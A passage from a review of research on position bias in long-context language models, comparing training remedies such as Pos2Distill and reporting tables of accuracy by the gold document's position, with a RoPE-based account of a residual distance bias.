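| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 50 documents | 17.8 | 3.0 | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 documents | 7.0 | 3.8 | 46% |
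| Ma and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 20 documents | 11.3 | 10.6 | 6% |

Pos2Distill's gains carried over to longer inputs when Mistral, trained only on 20-document inputs, was tested on 50 documents. But 50 documents come to about 8,000 tokens, a quarter of that model's window, so the test doesn't reach the lengths at which Veseli and colleagues saw primacy disappear. Ma and colleagues' version of Pos2Distill raised Vicuna's average accuracy by only 0.8 points, though they sampled one position per question, while Wang and colleagues recommend four to six.

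He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, trained a Chinese 13-billion-parameter model to repeat the question, give the numbers of the relevant documents and then answer. They varied where those documents appeared. On a passage-finding test, the model scored about 99 per cent at each of five positions. When they shuffled the documents in a question-answering test, its score fell by 3.7 points, compared with 17.3 for another model.

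Varied placement does not explain all of the improvement. Training on the same data without the first two steps gave a score of 1.3 per cent on the passage test, which measures the ability to name a document.

Gains on other tasks were uneven. An and colleagues' model improved from 42.4 to 62.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, but its scores on three summarisation tests rose by at most 0.5 points. He and colleagues also report weaker gains outside question answering and passage search. Wang and colleagues' retrieval training raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on a reasoning test by 3.3 points, while training on reasoning raised it by 7.1. Ma and colleagues' method raised Vicuna's accuracy on key-value lookups, which were not in its training, from 77.0 to 88.8 per cent. Boytsov and colleagues, who studied the ranking of long documents, had only limited success with removing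 the bias from the training data.

The success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the bias, because training on evenly placed answers could override a bias from any source, including the mask. The remedy that closed only 6 per cent of the gap is more informative. On Ma and colleagues' final test questions, Vicuna's accuracy with the gold document in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place changed as follows.

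| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| After | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

Training raised the model's average accuracy by 8.7 points and removed the dip in the middle, but accuracy now rose as the gold document moved toward the end of the input, even though the document had appeared equally often in every position during training. Ma and colleagues attribute this distance-based bias to RoPE. It appeared when twenty documents filled most of the model's 4,000-token window, and disappeared with ten documents or in a version with a 16,000-token window. Reducing the angle by which RoPE rotates each successive token also flattened the curve.
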